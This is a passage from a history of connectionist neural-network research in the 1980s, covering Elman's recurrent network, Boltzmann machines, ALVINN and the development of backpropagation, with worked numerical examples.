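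In reply, connectionists mostly defended the approach rather than the 1986 network. Rogers and McClelland argue that the main alternative, a rule for regular verbs and a separate memory for exceptions, wrongly separates the two kinds of verb. *Kept*, *said* and *left* all end in the sound *t* or *d*, as regular past tenses do. A separate memory would have to store that ending again for each verb, whereas a single network can use what it learns from regular verbs to learn these too. McClelland and Patterson add that a rule would be learned suddenly and applied regardless of a verb's sound or meaning, but children learn gradually, and both sound and meaning affect what people say.

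The objections are convincing against the original model, which coded words inadequately and made some errors that people do not make. They do not show that every network would fail in the same way, although Pinker and Prince blamed many of the failures on connectionism itself. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012), writing 25 years later, thought it unclear who had "won". They found that the model's main ideas had spread through the study of language, where researchers now pay more attention to the statistics of what people hear.

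### Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made a more general argument the same year in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They started from what they called *systematicity*. Anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. A symbolic theory explains this easily, because the two thoughts contain the same symbols in different positions, and a mind that can build one can build the other. In a network, the two thoughts might be unrelated patterns, so it could have one without the other.

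Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network cannot explain systematicity unless it has symbols that it can combine. They argued that a network with such symbols is only a way to build a symbolic system out of neurons, so psychologists would still need the symbolic theory.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had never rejected structured representations, and that Hinton and others had already tried to build them in networks. Several researchers then designed networks to meet the challenge, but according to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), it was generally unclear whether these networks had met it.

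The two sides disagreed partly about what would count as an explanation. Showing that a network can be systematic after suitable training does not explain why all human minds are systematic. Symbols alone do not guarantee systematicity either, because a programmer can write a symbolic program that accepts one sentence and rejects a related one. Fodor and Pylyshyn identified something that connectionists needed to explain, but did not prove that a connectionist explanation was impossible.

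### Elman's network

Jeffrey Elman, a linguist at UC San Diego, studied a problem that the past-tense model had avoided. Words arrive one after another, and what a word means depends on those before it. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, gave a network a simple memory by adapting a design by Michael Jordan, who had also worked at UC San Diego. After each word, the network copies the activity of its hidden units into a set of *context units*, which become part of the input for the next word:

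h(t) = f( W x(t) + U h(t − 1) )

y(t) = f( V h(t) )

Here x(t) is the current word, h(t) is the activity of the hidden units, h(t − 1) is the copy of that activity from the previous step, and y(t) is the output. W, U and V are tables of weights, and f converts each sum to a value between 0 and 1. Because h(t − 1) depended on h(t − 2), h(t) can retain some information about words from several steps earlier.

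Elman used a computer program to generate 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29, such as "woman smash plate". He joined them into one sequence of 27,534 words with no marks between sentences. Each word turned on a different input unit, so the encoding gave no information about the word's grammar or meaning. The network had 31 input units, 150 hidden units, 150 context units and 31 output units. It went through the sequence six times, predicting the next word at each step, and backpropagation adjusted the weights after each prediction.

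Nobody could predict every word, since a woman might smash a plate or a glass, so Elman compared the outputs with how often each word actually followed in the same context. He treated both as lists of 29 or more numbers and measured the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the lists have the same proportions. The average was 0.916.

He then recorded the hidden units' activity for each word and grouped similar patterns together. Nouns and verbs formed separate groups. Among the nouns, living things were separate from objects, and people from animals, with smaller groups for food and for things that break. These groups formed because words of the same type appear in similar places in sentences. "Man" and "woman" come before the same verbs, so similar hidden patterns lead to good predictions for both.

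Elman next replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", and ran the network without further training. The pattern for "zog" ended up where "man" had been, so the surrounding words alone were enough to place it.

A colleague, Tony Plate, warned that this kind of result could be misleading. Elman had averaged each word's patterns over all its contexts, and words of the same type have similar contexts, so the averages might look alike even in an untrained network. Elman repeated the analysis on the individual patterns, and every occurrence of a word was still in that word's own group. The classes were still easier to find than they would be in ordinary English, because the program had built its sentences from 13 classes of nouns and verbs. In a 1991 paper, Elman trained the same type of network on more complex sentences, with relative clauses inside one another.

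Elman's network and present-day large language models both learn by predicting what comes next, using backpropagation and without anyone labelling the nouns and verbs. Both start with an arbitrary code for each word and turn it into a distributed representation that changes with the context. They differ in scale and in how they use earlier text.

| | Elman's network | Typical large language model in 2026 |
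|---|---|---|
| Unit of text | Whole words, 29 in all | Words and parts of words (*tokens*), usually tens of thousands or more |
| Access to earlier text | 150 numbers, replaced after every word | *Attention*, which compares the current token directly with earlier ones |
| How far back the error signal goes | Only the current step | Every earlier token in the passage |
| Output | A score for each word; the scores need not add up to 1 | Probabilities that add up to 1 |
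| Number of weights | About 32,000 | Billions or more |
| Training text | 27,534 words | Often trillions of tokens |
| Later training | None | Usually further training to follow instructions and solve problems |

The second row matters most for long texts. Elman's network had to store everything it might need later in the same 150 numbers, so each new word could overwrite information about earlier ones. With attention, a model can use a name from thousands of words earlier without carrying it through every step in between.

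## Boltzmann machines and neural networks at Carnegie Mellon, 1982 to 1989

From 1982 to 1987 Geoffrey Hinton taught computer science at Carnegie Mellon, where Newell and Simon worked on symbolic AI. With Terrence Sejnowski, a biophysicist at Johns Hopkins University, he developed the Boltzmann machine, one of the first neural networks with trainable hidden units. It was too slow for most practical uses. Other researchers around Hinton also studied neural networks, and by early 1989 a Carnegie Mellon student had trained one to steer a van.

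### How Carnegie Mellon came to hire Hinton

Hinton had spent five years as a doctoral student with a supervisor who kept trying to talk him out of neural networks. After his first stay in San Diego, he took a job at a psychology research unit in Cambridge, England. His approach was still a minority one when the journalist Robert Wright interviewed him in 1983. Wright (2026) recalls in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983* that most people in AI then assumed programmers would have to build the meanings of words into a machine explicitly.

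Hinton said in the podcast *Machine Learning: How Did We Get Here?* that Scott Fahlman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon who knew him from workshops, pushed the department to hire him. Fahlman worked on symbolic AI but wanted to run it on computers with a great many processors. In *Massively Parallel Architectures for AI*, Fahlman, Hinton and Sejnowski (1983) argued that some kinds of intelligent behaviour need enormous computing power, and that parallel machines were the most plausible way to provide it.

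When Nico Habermann, the head of the department, offered Hinton the job, Hinton warned him that he didn't know any computer science. Habermann replied that the department had other people who did. Hinton accepted before they had discussed his salary, which was $26,000. By his account, this was $10,000 less than the next lowest-paid professor earned.

Allen Newell did not believe in neural networks, but Hinton told the University of Edinburgh in 2024 that Newell thought a large AI department should have one person working on them in case they worked. A result in speech recognition also worried Newell, because a simple statistical model that learned from data had beaten an elaborate symbolic system. Herbert Simon was harder to persuade. When Hinton said that people must process the features of a letter in parallel to recognise it, Simon asked how he knew they didn't process them one at a time.

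### Random units, energy and temperature

Hinton and Sejnowski lived 250 miles apart. About once a month, one drove to the other's city, and they spent the weekend working on Boltzmann machines. They published the full learning method with David Ackley, also of Carnegie Mellon. The System Development Foundation paid for the research.

Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, started from Hopfield's network and its energy function. Each unit's state, s, is 1 (on) or 0 (off). The energy is

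E = −Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ θᵢ sᵢ

where the first sum counts each pair of units once and θᵢ is the threshold of unit i.

Hopfield's network settles in a nearby energy valley, which is what a memory needs. Ackley and colleagues wanted to find the best interpretation of an input, such as an image, and that meant finding the lowest valley. Their units therefore switch on at random, with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−ΔE/T))

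Here ΔE is the unit's weighted input minus its threshold, which equals how much switching the unit on lowers the energy. T is the *temperature*, which sets how random the units are. If ΔE is 2, the unit switches on 62 per cent of the time at a temperature of 4, 88 per cent of the time at 1, and almost always at 0.25.

If the network runs for long enough at one temperature, it reaches *thermal equilibrium*. The units keep switching, but the probability of each overall state settles at a value proportional to e^(−E/T). Physicists call this the Boltzmann distribution, after Ludwig Boltzmann, and the machine is named after it. At low temperatures the network favours the best states but takes a long time to reach equilibrium. Ackley and colleagues therefore started hot and cooled the network gradually, a technique that other researchers had recently borrowed from metalworking.

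### What a hidden unit adds

The *visible* units receive the data, and the rest are *hidden*. Hinton recalled in Sana's podcast interview *Geoffrey Hinton* that the word "hidden" came from Peter Brown, an IBM speech researcher taking a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. Brown taught him about hidden Markov models, which are statistical models with unobserved variables, and the two decided that "hidden" was a good name for the units too.

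One hidden unit is enough to store the exclusive-or table, which a Hopfield network with three units cannot do. Call the visible units a, b and c, where c should be 1 if exactly one of a and b is 1, and call the hidden unit h. Then choose the weights and thresholds so that the energy is

E = (a + b − c − 2h)²

Multiplied out, this gives, for example, a weight of −2 between a and b and a weight of 4 between a and h.

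| a, b, c | Correct row? | Energy with h off | Energy with h on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | Yes | 0 | 4 |
| 1, 0, 1 | Yes | 0 | 4 |
| 0, 1, 1 | Yes | 0 | 4 |
| 1, 1, 0 | Yes | 4 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | No | 1 | 9 |
| 1, 0, 0 | No | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | No | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | No | 1 | 1 |

Only the correct rows can reach an energy of 0. When the network runs freely, it shows a correct row about 61 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 97 per cent at 0.25. In this solution h detects whether a and b are both on, but the table of examples has no column for h, so a learning rule has to find a use for it.

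### The two phases of learning

The Boltzmann machine learns by comparing its behaviour in two conditions:

1. **With data.** The trainer holds the visible units at one training example after another. The hidden units settle to equilibrium each time, and the trainer measures pᵢⱼ, the probability that units i and j are on together.
2. **Without data.** All the units run freely, and the trainer measures the same probability again. Call it p′ᵢⱼ.

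Each weight then changes by

Δwᵢⱼ = ε (pᵢⱼ − p′ᵢⱼ)

where ε (epsilon) sets the size of the step. If two units are on together more often with the data than without, the rule raises the weight between them. If they are on together more often when the network runs freely, it lowers the weight.

The simplest case is a network with two visible units, no hidden units, thresholds of zero and a temperature of 1. Suppose both units are on in 40 per cent of the training examples, and that each of the other three patterns makes up 20 per cent. The free-running network has both units on with probability e^w / (3 + e^w). With ε = 1, learning goes as follows:

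| Step | Weight | p, with data | p′, without data | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.250 | +0.150 |
| 2 | 0.150 | 0.400 | 0.279 | +0.121 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.400 | 0.304 | +0.096 |
| Limit | 0.693 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0 |

At the limit the network produces all four patterns exactly as often as they occur in the data.

The rule is gradient descent on a measure of how far the network's patterns are from the data:

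G = Σ P ln(P / P′)

P is the probability of a visible pattern in the data, P′ is its probability when the network runs freely, and the sum covers all the patterns. G is zero only if the two probabilities match for every pattern. In the example, G starts at 0.054. G's slope is easy to find because the logarithm of a state's probability depends on its energy, and the energy is a simple sum of the weights. For any weight, the slope is −(pᵢⱼ − p′ᵢⱼ)/T, even if one or both of the units it connects are hidden.

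This was a new way to identify which connections caused a network's mistakes. Ackley and colleagues wrote that many people in AI had come to believe that no general method existed. Their rule needs only information about the two units that a weight connects, which made it attractive as a theory of the brain. Hinton pointed out in a later article, *Boltzmann Machines*, that the rule, unlike backpropagation, does not require the network to send errors backwards. However, the rule guarantees only a move downhill in G, so a network with hidden units can still get stuck with a poor set of weights.

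### The encoder experiment

Ackley and colleagues tested the rule on a problem with a known best answer. The smallest version had two groups of four visible units. In each training example, one unit was on in each group, and the two units were in matching positions. The groups were connected only through two hidden units, which have four on-off patterns, just enough to give each of the four examples its own code. All the weights began at zero, so the network had to learn a code that both groups shared.

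In the simulations, the researchers raised or lowered each weight by 2, depending on which probability was larger, because steps proportional to the difference tended to be too slow or to overshoot. They also flipped some of the units in the examples at random. Without this noise, the network would have needed infinitely large weights to give zero probability to patterns that never occurred.

The network first learned that only one unit in each group should be on, which cut the number of likely patterns from 256 to 16. It then began to use the hidden units, usually giving two examples the same code. The two visible units that shared a code gradually inhibited each other until one moved to an unused code.

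| Units in each group | Hidden units | Runs | Result | Median learning cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 250 | Found all four codes every time | 110 |
| 4 | 3 | 200 | Found four codes, each differing from the others in at least two units | 270 |
| 8 | 3 | 20 | Found all eight codes in 16 runs and seven in the rest | 1,570 |

In a larger test with 40 units in each group and 10 hidden units, the trained network gave the right answer 98.6 per cent of the time if it cooled slowly. The experiment showed that hidden units could learn a distributed representation, which researchers had until then mostly designed by hand. The problem was still very small, and the longest run with four units in each group and two hidden units took 1,810 cycles.

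### Why training was slow

The network had to settle to equilibrium before every measurement. In the smallest encoder, one learning cycle involved 16 rounds of cooling and measurement, which gave the units about 1,900 chances in total to change state. A typical run took about 200,000 such chances to learn four examples, and an ordinary computer had to simulate them one at a time.

Random variation made matters worse. If two units are on together about half the time, an estimate of that probability from 100 independent samples has a typical error of 0.05. The difference between two such estimates has a typical error of 0.07, which would hide a true difference of 0.01.

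Hinton now calls Boltzmann machines "a great idea that never worked that well", and no longer thinks the brain works that way. The original design has little practical use today, but a simplified version, without connections between hidden units or between visible units, became useful twenty years later. Parts of the mathematics are also still in use. Minimising G is equivalent to finding the weights that make the data most likely, and developers use the same principle in the first stage of training large language models. These models also usually generate each word by sampling from a Boltzmann distribution with an adjustable temperature, although the formula comes from nineteenth-century physics.

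### Fahlman's faster training methods

By the late 1980s most researchers had turned to backpropagation, which was also slow. Fahlman began to study how to speed it up, using encoder problems like those of Ackley and colleagues as tests. In 1988 he published a method called Quickprop. Ordinary gradient descent uses only the current slope of the error. Quickprop also uses the previous slope, assumes that the error curve for each weight is a parabola, and jumps to its lowest point:

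Δw = S / (S_previous − S) · Δw_previous

where S is the slope. Suppose the error is (w − 3)², and a first step has taken w from 0 to 1.2. The slope has gone from −6 to −3.6, so the next step is −3.6 / (−6 + 3.6) × 1.2 = 1.8. This takes w straight to 3, where the error is zero. Real error curves are not parabolas, and changing one weight alters the curves for the others, so Fahlman limited how quickly the steps could grow.

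In 1990 he and Christian Lebiere published cascade-correlation, which starts with a network that has no hidden units and adds them one at a time. It trains each new unit to follow the network's remaining error, then freezes the unit's incoming weights. Few people use either method now, but popular training methods still adjust the step size separately for each weight.

### ALVINN, the network that steered a van

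Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, used backpropagation to train a network to follow a road. Pomerleau (1989), in *ALVINN*, described the design:

- **Inputs.** There were 1,217: a camera image of 30 by 32 points, an image of 8 by 32 points from a laser range finder, and one unit that recorded whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image.
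- **Hidden units.** There were 29 in a single layer, each with connections from every input.
- **Outputs.** Forty-five units stood for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, and the van followed the most active one. The last unit reported whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings.

To train the network on real images, Pomerleau would have needed photographs of many roads in many conditions, and moving the camera would have made them useless. He instead wrote a program that drew artificial roads, with nearly 200 adjustable features such as width, curvature and shadows, and used it to make 1,200 training images. After 40 passes through them, the network chose a direction within two units of the correct one on about 90 per cent of new artificial images.

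In its real test, ALVINN drove the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van with computers on board, along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus. It drove in sunny autumn weather at half a metre per second, slower than walking pace. Another Carnegie Mellon group had driven the same path at twice the speed with conventional image processing, but on a faster computer. Pomerleau's best argument for the network was its short development time. Training took half an hour, while the conventional programs had taken many months to reach similar accuracy.

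No one specified which features the hidden units should detect. When all the training roads had the same width, most units responded to whole roads in one to three positions. When the widths varied, a typical unit responded to just one edge of the road.

Waibel's *ALVINN* describes a later, smaller version of the network with 960 inputs, 4 hidden units, 30 outputs and 3,994 weights. Pomerleau trained the network on live sensor data, and it eventually reached 55 miles per hour on real highways in light traffic, according to VisionBib's *CMU Road Followers, ALVINN YARF MANIAC*.

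ALVINN is probably the most relevant of these projects to current engineering, because many robots and driving systems still learn by imitating people. It also showed that a network trained only on good driving does not learn to recover from its own mistakes. Pomerleau recognised this in 1989 and suggested starting the training with artificial images that showed the van off course.

### The 1986 summer school and the students

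James McClelland moved from San Diego to Carnegie Mellon's psychology department in 1984, so he and Hinton, two of the three people who had planned to edit *Parallel Distributed Processing*, were in Pittsburgh while the group finished it. Hinton found the students unusually committed. A few weeks after he arrived, he went to the laboratory at about nine on a Saturday night because he had no friends in the city yet, and found it full of people working. In 1986 he taught a course called "Architectures for Intelligence" with Newell and Tom Mitchell, according to Spice (2019), in *Hinton Shares 2019 Turing Award for Deep Learning*.

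That summer Hinton, Sejnowski and David Touretzky of Carnegie Mellon ran a summer school on neural networks for graduate students and young researchers. A group photograph published by Rutgers University was probably taken there, although the caption does not name the event. It shows McClelland, Ackley, Michael Jordan, the reinforcement-learning researcher Andrew Barto, the future neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, and Yann LeCun, then a doctoral student in Paris. LeCun had been looking for others who studied neural networks when few did, and an interview excerpt in Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* describes Hinton as one of the "soulmates" he found. LeCun later worked under Hinton as a postdoctoral researcher.

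The school became a series. Touretzky, Elman and the other editors of the 1990 proceedings, *Connectionist Models*, came from Carnegie Mellon, UC San Diego, the Salk Institute and Toronto. The field had few specialists, and these meetings gave students contacts that their own departments often could not.

In about 2006 Richard Szeliski, who had studied with Hinton at Carnegie Mellon, told him that Nvidia's graphics processors could greatly speed up neural networks. Hinton's group in Toronto later relied on these chips. Such contacts with former students probably did more for deep learning than the Boltzmann machine's original design or Fahlman's methods.

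### Why Hinton left for Toronto

Hinton moved to the University of Toronto in 1987, according to the Honda Foundation's *Curriculum Vitae of Dr. Geoffrey E. Hinton*. He has given military funding as a main reason. "I didn't want to take Defense Department money," he says in a video transcribed in Coconote's *Jeff Hinton's Journey in Artificial Intelligence*, because he disliked the purposes his research might serve. Refusing that money was a constraint at Carnegie Mellon, where the Office of Naval Research and the Defense Department's research agency helped pay for projects such as ALVINN.

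Politics also influenced Hinton's move to Canada. *Toronto Life* reports that Hinton, a socialist, was troubled by President Reagan's foreign policy, especially in Central America. He told Global News' *Tech in T.O* that Canadian society was part of the attraction.

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which supports basic research, also made it possible for Hinton to leave Carnegie Mellon by making him a fellow. He recalled the appeal of going to a "civilized town" where he could "just get on with it". By then he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams had published their 1986 paper in *Nature* on backpropagation, a method he had once considered a much worse idea than Boltzmann machines.

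## Backpropagation at UC San Diego and Carnegie Mellon, 1982 to 1986

Backpropagation calculates how each weight in a layered network affects the network's error, including the weights on connections into hidden units. David Rumelhart worked it out at UC San Diego in early 1982, unaware that Linnainmaa, Amari and Werbos had published closely related methods. Geoffrey Hinton at first thought it would fail, and for about two years both men mostly worked on other things. Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams, who was also at San Diego, described the method in a long report, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1985), and a short paper in *Nature*, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986).

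### The algorithm for one hidden layer

In a network with several inputs xᵢ, one layer of hidden units hⱼ and one output unit y, wⱼᵢ is the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and vⱼ is the weight from hidden unit j to the output. Each unit also has a *bias*, which serves as a threshold and is the weight on an extra input that is always 1.

Gradient descent needs units whose output changes smoothly. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams mostly used the *logistic function*

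f(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

where s is the unit's weighted sum. This is the curve that gives the probability of switching on in a Boltzmann machine, but here the unit simply outputs the number. Its slope is f(s) × (1 − f(s)), so a unit with an output of 0.5 has a slope of 0.25, and a unit close to 0 or 1 has almost none.

One training step has five parts:

1. **Forward pass.** Calculate each hidden unit, hⱼ = f(Σ wⱼᵢ xᵢ), and then the output, y = f(Σ vⱼ hⱼ).
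2. **Error.** Compare the output with the target t: E = ½ (t − y)².
3. **Error term for the output unit.** As y rises, E falls at the rate (t − y). As the output unit's sum rises, y rises at the rate y(1 − y). Multiplying the two gives the rate at which E falls as the sum rises: δ = (t − y) · y(1 − y).
4. **Error terms for the hidden units.** Hidden unit j affects the output unit's sum through the weight vⱼ, and its own slope is hⱼ(1 − hⱼ). Its error term is therefore δⱼ = δ · vⱼ · hⱼ(1 − hⱼ).
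5. **Weight update.** Change each weight in proportion to the error term of the unit it leads to and the signal it carries: Δvⱼ = η δ hⱼ and Δwⱼᵢ = η δⱼ xᵢ.

The weight update has the same form as the Widrow-Hoff rule, which the San Diego group called the delta rule, so they named their method the *generalised delta rule*. Earlier neural-network researchers had lacked the fourth part. Nobody knows what a hidden unit's output should be, but the calculation shows whether raising it would reduce the error and by how much. If a hidden unit feeds several units, the calculation adds up their error terms, each multiplied by the connecting weight. With more hidden layers, the same calculation continues backwards one layer at a time. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass.

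### One training step on exclusive-or

Suppose a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output has to learn exclusive-or. It receives the inputs 1 and 0, for which the target is 1. Its nine weights start with the small arbitrary values listed in the second table. The results below come from unrounded numbers.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sum at hidden unit 1 | 0.2 × 1 − 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 | 0.3 |
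| h₁ | f(0.3) | 0.5744 |
| Sum at hidden unit 2 | −0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 − 0.1 | −0.2 |
| h₂ | f(−0.2) | 0.4502 |
| Sum at the output unit | 0.3 × 0.5744 − 0.2 × 0.4502 + 0.1 | 0.1823 |
| y | f(0.1823) | 0.5454 |
| E | ½ × (1 − 0.5454)² | 0.1033 |
| δ | 0.4546 × 0.5454 × 0.4546 | 0.1127 |
| δ₁ | 0.1127 × 0.3 × 0.5744 × 0.4256 | 0.0083 |
| δ₂ | 0.1127 × (−0.2) × 0.4502 × 0.5498 | −0.0056 |

The second hidden unit has a negative error term because it inhibits the output, which is too low. With η = 0.5, the weights change as follows:

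| Weight | Old value | Change | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to hidden unit 1 | 0.2 | +0.0041 | 0.2041 |
| Input 2 to hidden unit 1 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Bias of hidden unit 1 | 0.1 | +0.0041 | 0.1041 |
| Input 1 to hidden unit 2 | −0.1 | −0.0028 | −0.1028 |
| Input 2 to hidden unit 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Bias of hidden unit 2 | −0.1 | −0.0028 | −0.1028 |
| Hidden unit 1 to output | 0.3 | +0.0324 | 0.3324 |
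| Hidden unit 2 to output | −0.2 | +0.0254 | −0.1746 |
| Bias of output | 0.1 | +0.0563 | 0.1563 |

The weights from input 2 stay the same because that input was 0. If the network receives the same inputs again, its output rises from 0.5454 to 0.5670, and the error falls from 0.1033 to 0.0937.

The step also raises the output for the inputs 0 and 0 from 0.541 to 0.562, further from the target of 0. The network has to go through all four examples many times before the hidden units become different enough to give the right output for all of them. Yves Chauvin, a student in the San Diego laboratory, found that a network with two hidden units needed about 245 presentations on average with η = 0.25, compared with about 120 for a network with 32 hidden units.

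### From Rumelhart's idea to the 1985 report

Rumelhart told Anderson and Rosenfeld (1993), in *Interview with David E. Rumelhart*, that he wanted to train networks with more than one layer and knew how Rosenblatt had tried to do it. In 1962 Rosenblatt had described a "back-propagating error-correction procedure", which used rules of thumb to send error signals back to the hidden units. Rumelhart looked for a principled version. He first treated each unit's output as the sum of its inputs, worked out how to train such a network, and then restored the smooth curve that converts each sum into an output.

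Hinton was visiting San Diego again that year. In DeepLearning.AI's *Geoffrey Hinton interview*, he says that he, Rumelhart and Williams developed the algorithm in early 1982, but that it was mainly Rumelhart's idea. Hinton suggested a clearer way to derive it. He told Patel, in *Geoffrey Hinton on the algorithm powering modern AI*, that he encouraged Rumelhart to define a measure of error and do gradient descent on it. Most people who studied learning rules at the time did not derive them that way, though it seems obvious now.

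The accounts describe Williams's part in much less detail. The Golden Goose Award describes him as a mathematician and says he and Hinton worked with Rumelhart to develop the method. He was already studying the mathematics of neural networks, and in November 1983 the San Diego institute issued his report on rules for activating their units.

Hinton also had objections, which he described in an interview from the same series as Rumelhart's. The first came from Rosenblatt's book. If all the weights start equal, every hidden unit receives the same error signal, so the units all change identically and never learn different features. Small random starting weights solve this problem. His second objection was that gradient descent would get stuck in a *local minimum*, a set of weights that is not the best but that any small change makes worse. He then tested whether a backpropagation network would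 quickly relearn something it had partly forgotten, and lost interest when it did not.

Terrence Sejnowski was quicker to see the value of backpropagation. Rumelhart showed him the method in 1983, and Sejnowski found in simulations that it was about ten times as fast as a Boltzmann machine and more accurate if he let it run longer. But Rumelhart was not yet committed to it. At a meeting in Pittsburgh that year, he had slides for a talk on backpropagation and another on competitive learning, a method in which hidden units compete to respond to each input, and he chose to give the second. He had also considered using hidden units in the past-tense model, until he and McClelland found a way to code the sounds that made hidden units unnecessary.

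Hinton returned to backpropagation only after spending more than a year trying to improve Boltzmann machines. They got worse if he trained them for too long, because their weights grew so large that the networks no longer reached thermal equilibrium, which the learning rule assumes. Nobody in his research group at Carnegie Mellon would volunteer to program backpropagation. He had taught them that real neurons send all-or-none pulses, so they considered units that send exact numbers ridiculous. He wrote the program himself over a weekend.

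Hinton first tried backpropagation on the encoder problem with eight patterns and three hidden units. When he did not find the eight on-off codes that a Boltzmann machine has to use in the trained network, he concluded that the method had failed. Then he saw that the error was zero. The 1985 report describes one such solution, in which the hidden units represented four of the eight patterns with a value of about 0.5 in one position. The first pattern, for example, was 0.5, 0, 0 and the eighth was 0, 0, 0.5.

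Rumelhart recalled that they wrote the paper in the spring of 1985. The San Diego institute issued it as a report that September. It also became a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, and Hinton described the chapter as a late addition. The Office of Naval Research and the System Development Foundation paid for the work.

Hinton withdrew as an editor of the book at almost the same time, which is harder to explain. He told Mitchell, in *Machine Learning*, that he then considered backpropagation "a silly idea", although he had put his name on the report. The best explanation is probably that he judged backpropagation and Boltzmann machines by different standards. Backpropagation solved problems faster, but he still thought Boltzmann machines were a better theory of the brain.

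### Experiments in the 1985 report

Rumelhart and colleagues tested the method on about a dozen small problems. They usually trained the output units towards 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0, because a logistic unit can reach 1 or 0 only if its weights are infinitely large. They also added *momentum*, which gives each weight change a share of the previous one:

Δw(n + 1) = η δ × (signal) + α Δw(n)

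With α = 0.9, a weight that keeps receiving the same push eventually moves ten times as far per step as it would with α = 0. Pushes in alternating directions mostly cancel out.

The network learned parity for patterns of up to eight inputs. With four inputs and four hidden units, it learned to turn on one more hidden unit for each input that was 0. The hidden units had alternately positive and negative effects on the output, so the answer changed each time the number of 0s went up by one. Learning this took 2,825 presentations of each of the 16 patterns. The result is consistent with Minsky and Papert's theorem about parity, because each hidden unit could take input from the whole pattern, as the theorem requires. It also shows that a network can learn such units without someone designing them.

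In another problem, the network had to distinguish a T from a C, each made of five squares, in four orientations and at any position. Each hidden unit received input from a three-by-three region of squares, and Rumelhart and colleagues made all the hidden units share the same weights, as Fukushima had done in the neocognitron. In one solution, the centre of the region had a weight of +2 and each square around it had a weight of −1. The end of a T's stem can cover the centre and only one other square, for a total of +1. A C that covers the centre also covers at least two other squares, so its total is never above 0. The network found this and several other solutions after 5,000 to 10,000 presentations of the eight shapes.

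The method also works for networks with loops. A network that runs for six steps behaves like a six-layer network with the same weights in every layer, so the error can pass back through the steps as it would through layers. Rumelhart and colleagues used this to teach a network sequences such as AD1221. The first letter determined the first two numbers (A meant 12) and the second letter the last two (D meant 21). They trained a network with 30 hidden units on 20 of the 25 possible sequences. The network completed four of the remaining five correctly, and all five when they retrained it from different random weights.

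This was one of the few experiments that tested the network on new examples. In most of the experiments, the network was trained on every possible example, so the results show that backpropagation can find suitable weights, but not whether the network could handle new ones. Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged that in small problems the network sometimes found solutions that did not generalise.

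### Symmetry and the family trees

Rumelhart and colleagues chose two problems for their paper in *Nature*. The first was to decide whether a row of six inputs, each 0 or 1, is symmetrical about its centre. No single input provides any evidence of symmetry, so the network needs hidden units. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns, it learned the task with only two hidden units, using a solution the researchers had not thought of.

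The weights from the six inputs to the first hidden unit were

14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6, −14.2

and those to the second were almost exactly the same with the signs reversed. Inputs in mirror-image positions have opposite weights, so a symmetrical pattern adds up to about zero. A negative bias then keeps both hidden units off, and the output unit, which has a positive bias, comes on.

| Pattern | Sum from inputs, hidden unit 1 | Sum from inputs, hidden unit 2 | Result |
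|---|---|---|---|
| 101101 | 0 | 0 | Both off, so the output is on |
| 100010 | 17.8 | −17.8 | Unit 1 turns the output off |
| 010000 | −3.6 | 3.6 | Unit 2 turns the output off |

The sizes of the weights are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, like the place values in a binary number, so each of the eight possible patterns on the left gives a different sum. Only the pattern's mirror image on the right can cancel that sum.

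The second problem used two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each. Hinton turned them into 104 facts, each with a person, a relationship and a second person, such as "Colin has aunt Margaret". The 12 relationships included father, wife, niece and uncle. The network received the first two parts of each fact and had to produce the third. Some questions had two answers. Colin, for example, also had an aunt called Jennifer.

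| Layer | Units | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 24 and 12 | One unit for each person and one for each relationship |
| First hidden layer | 6 and 6 | A code for the person and a code for the relationship |
| Second hidden layer | 12 | Combines the two codes |
| Third hidden layer | 6 | A code for the answer |
| Output | 24 | One unit for each person |

The network's input did not include anyone's nationality, age or parents. But the network had only six units to represent 24 people, so it had to learn features that many of the facts shared. Rumelhart and colleagues trained it on 100 of the facts for 1,500 passes, shrinking every weight by 0.2 per cent after each change so that only the useful weights stayed large.

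They then examined the six units that represented the first person. One distinguished English people from Italians, another recorded the person's generation, and a third recorded the branch of the family. Most of the units ignored nationality, so an English person and the Italian in the same position in the other family had similar codes. As a result, what the network learned about one family also helped with the other. Hinton explained to Mitchell how the network used these features. An uncle is one generation older, so if the first person belongs to the second generation, the answer must belong to the first.

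The network correctly answered the four questions that the researchers had left out of its training, but four is too few to measure how well it would generalise. The features it learned are stronger evidence, because its inputs did not explicitly encode generations or branches, and these features explain how it could answer new questions. However, the problem made them unusually easy to learn, because the two trees were identical in structure and the data contained no errors. The 1985 report had warned that hidden units often have no simple interpretation.

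Hinton now describes this network as a tiny language model, because it turned symbols into features and used them to predict the next symbol. It could only choose its answers from a set of 24 people, and it could not use a longer context.

### Local minima and the brain

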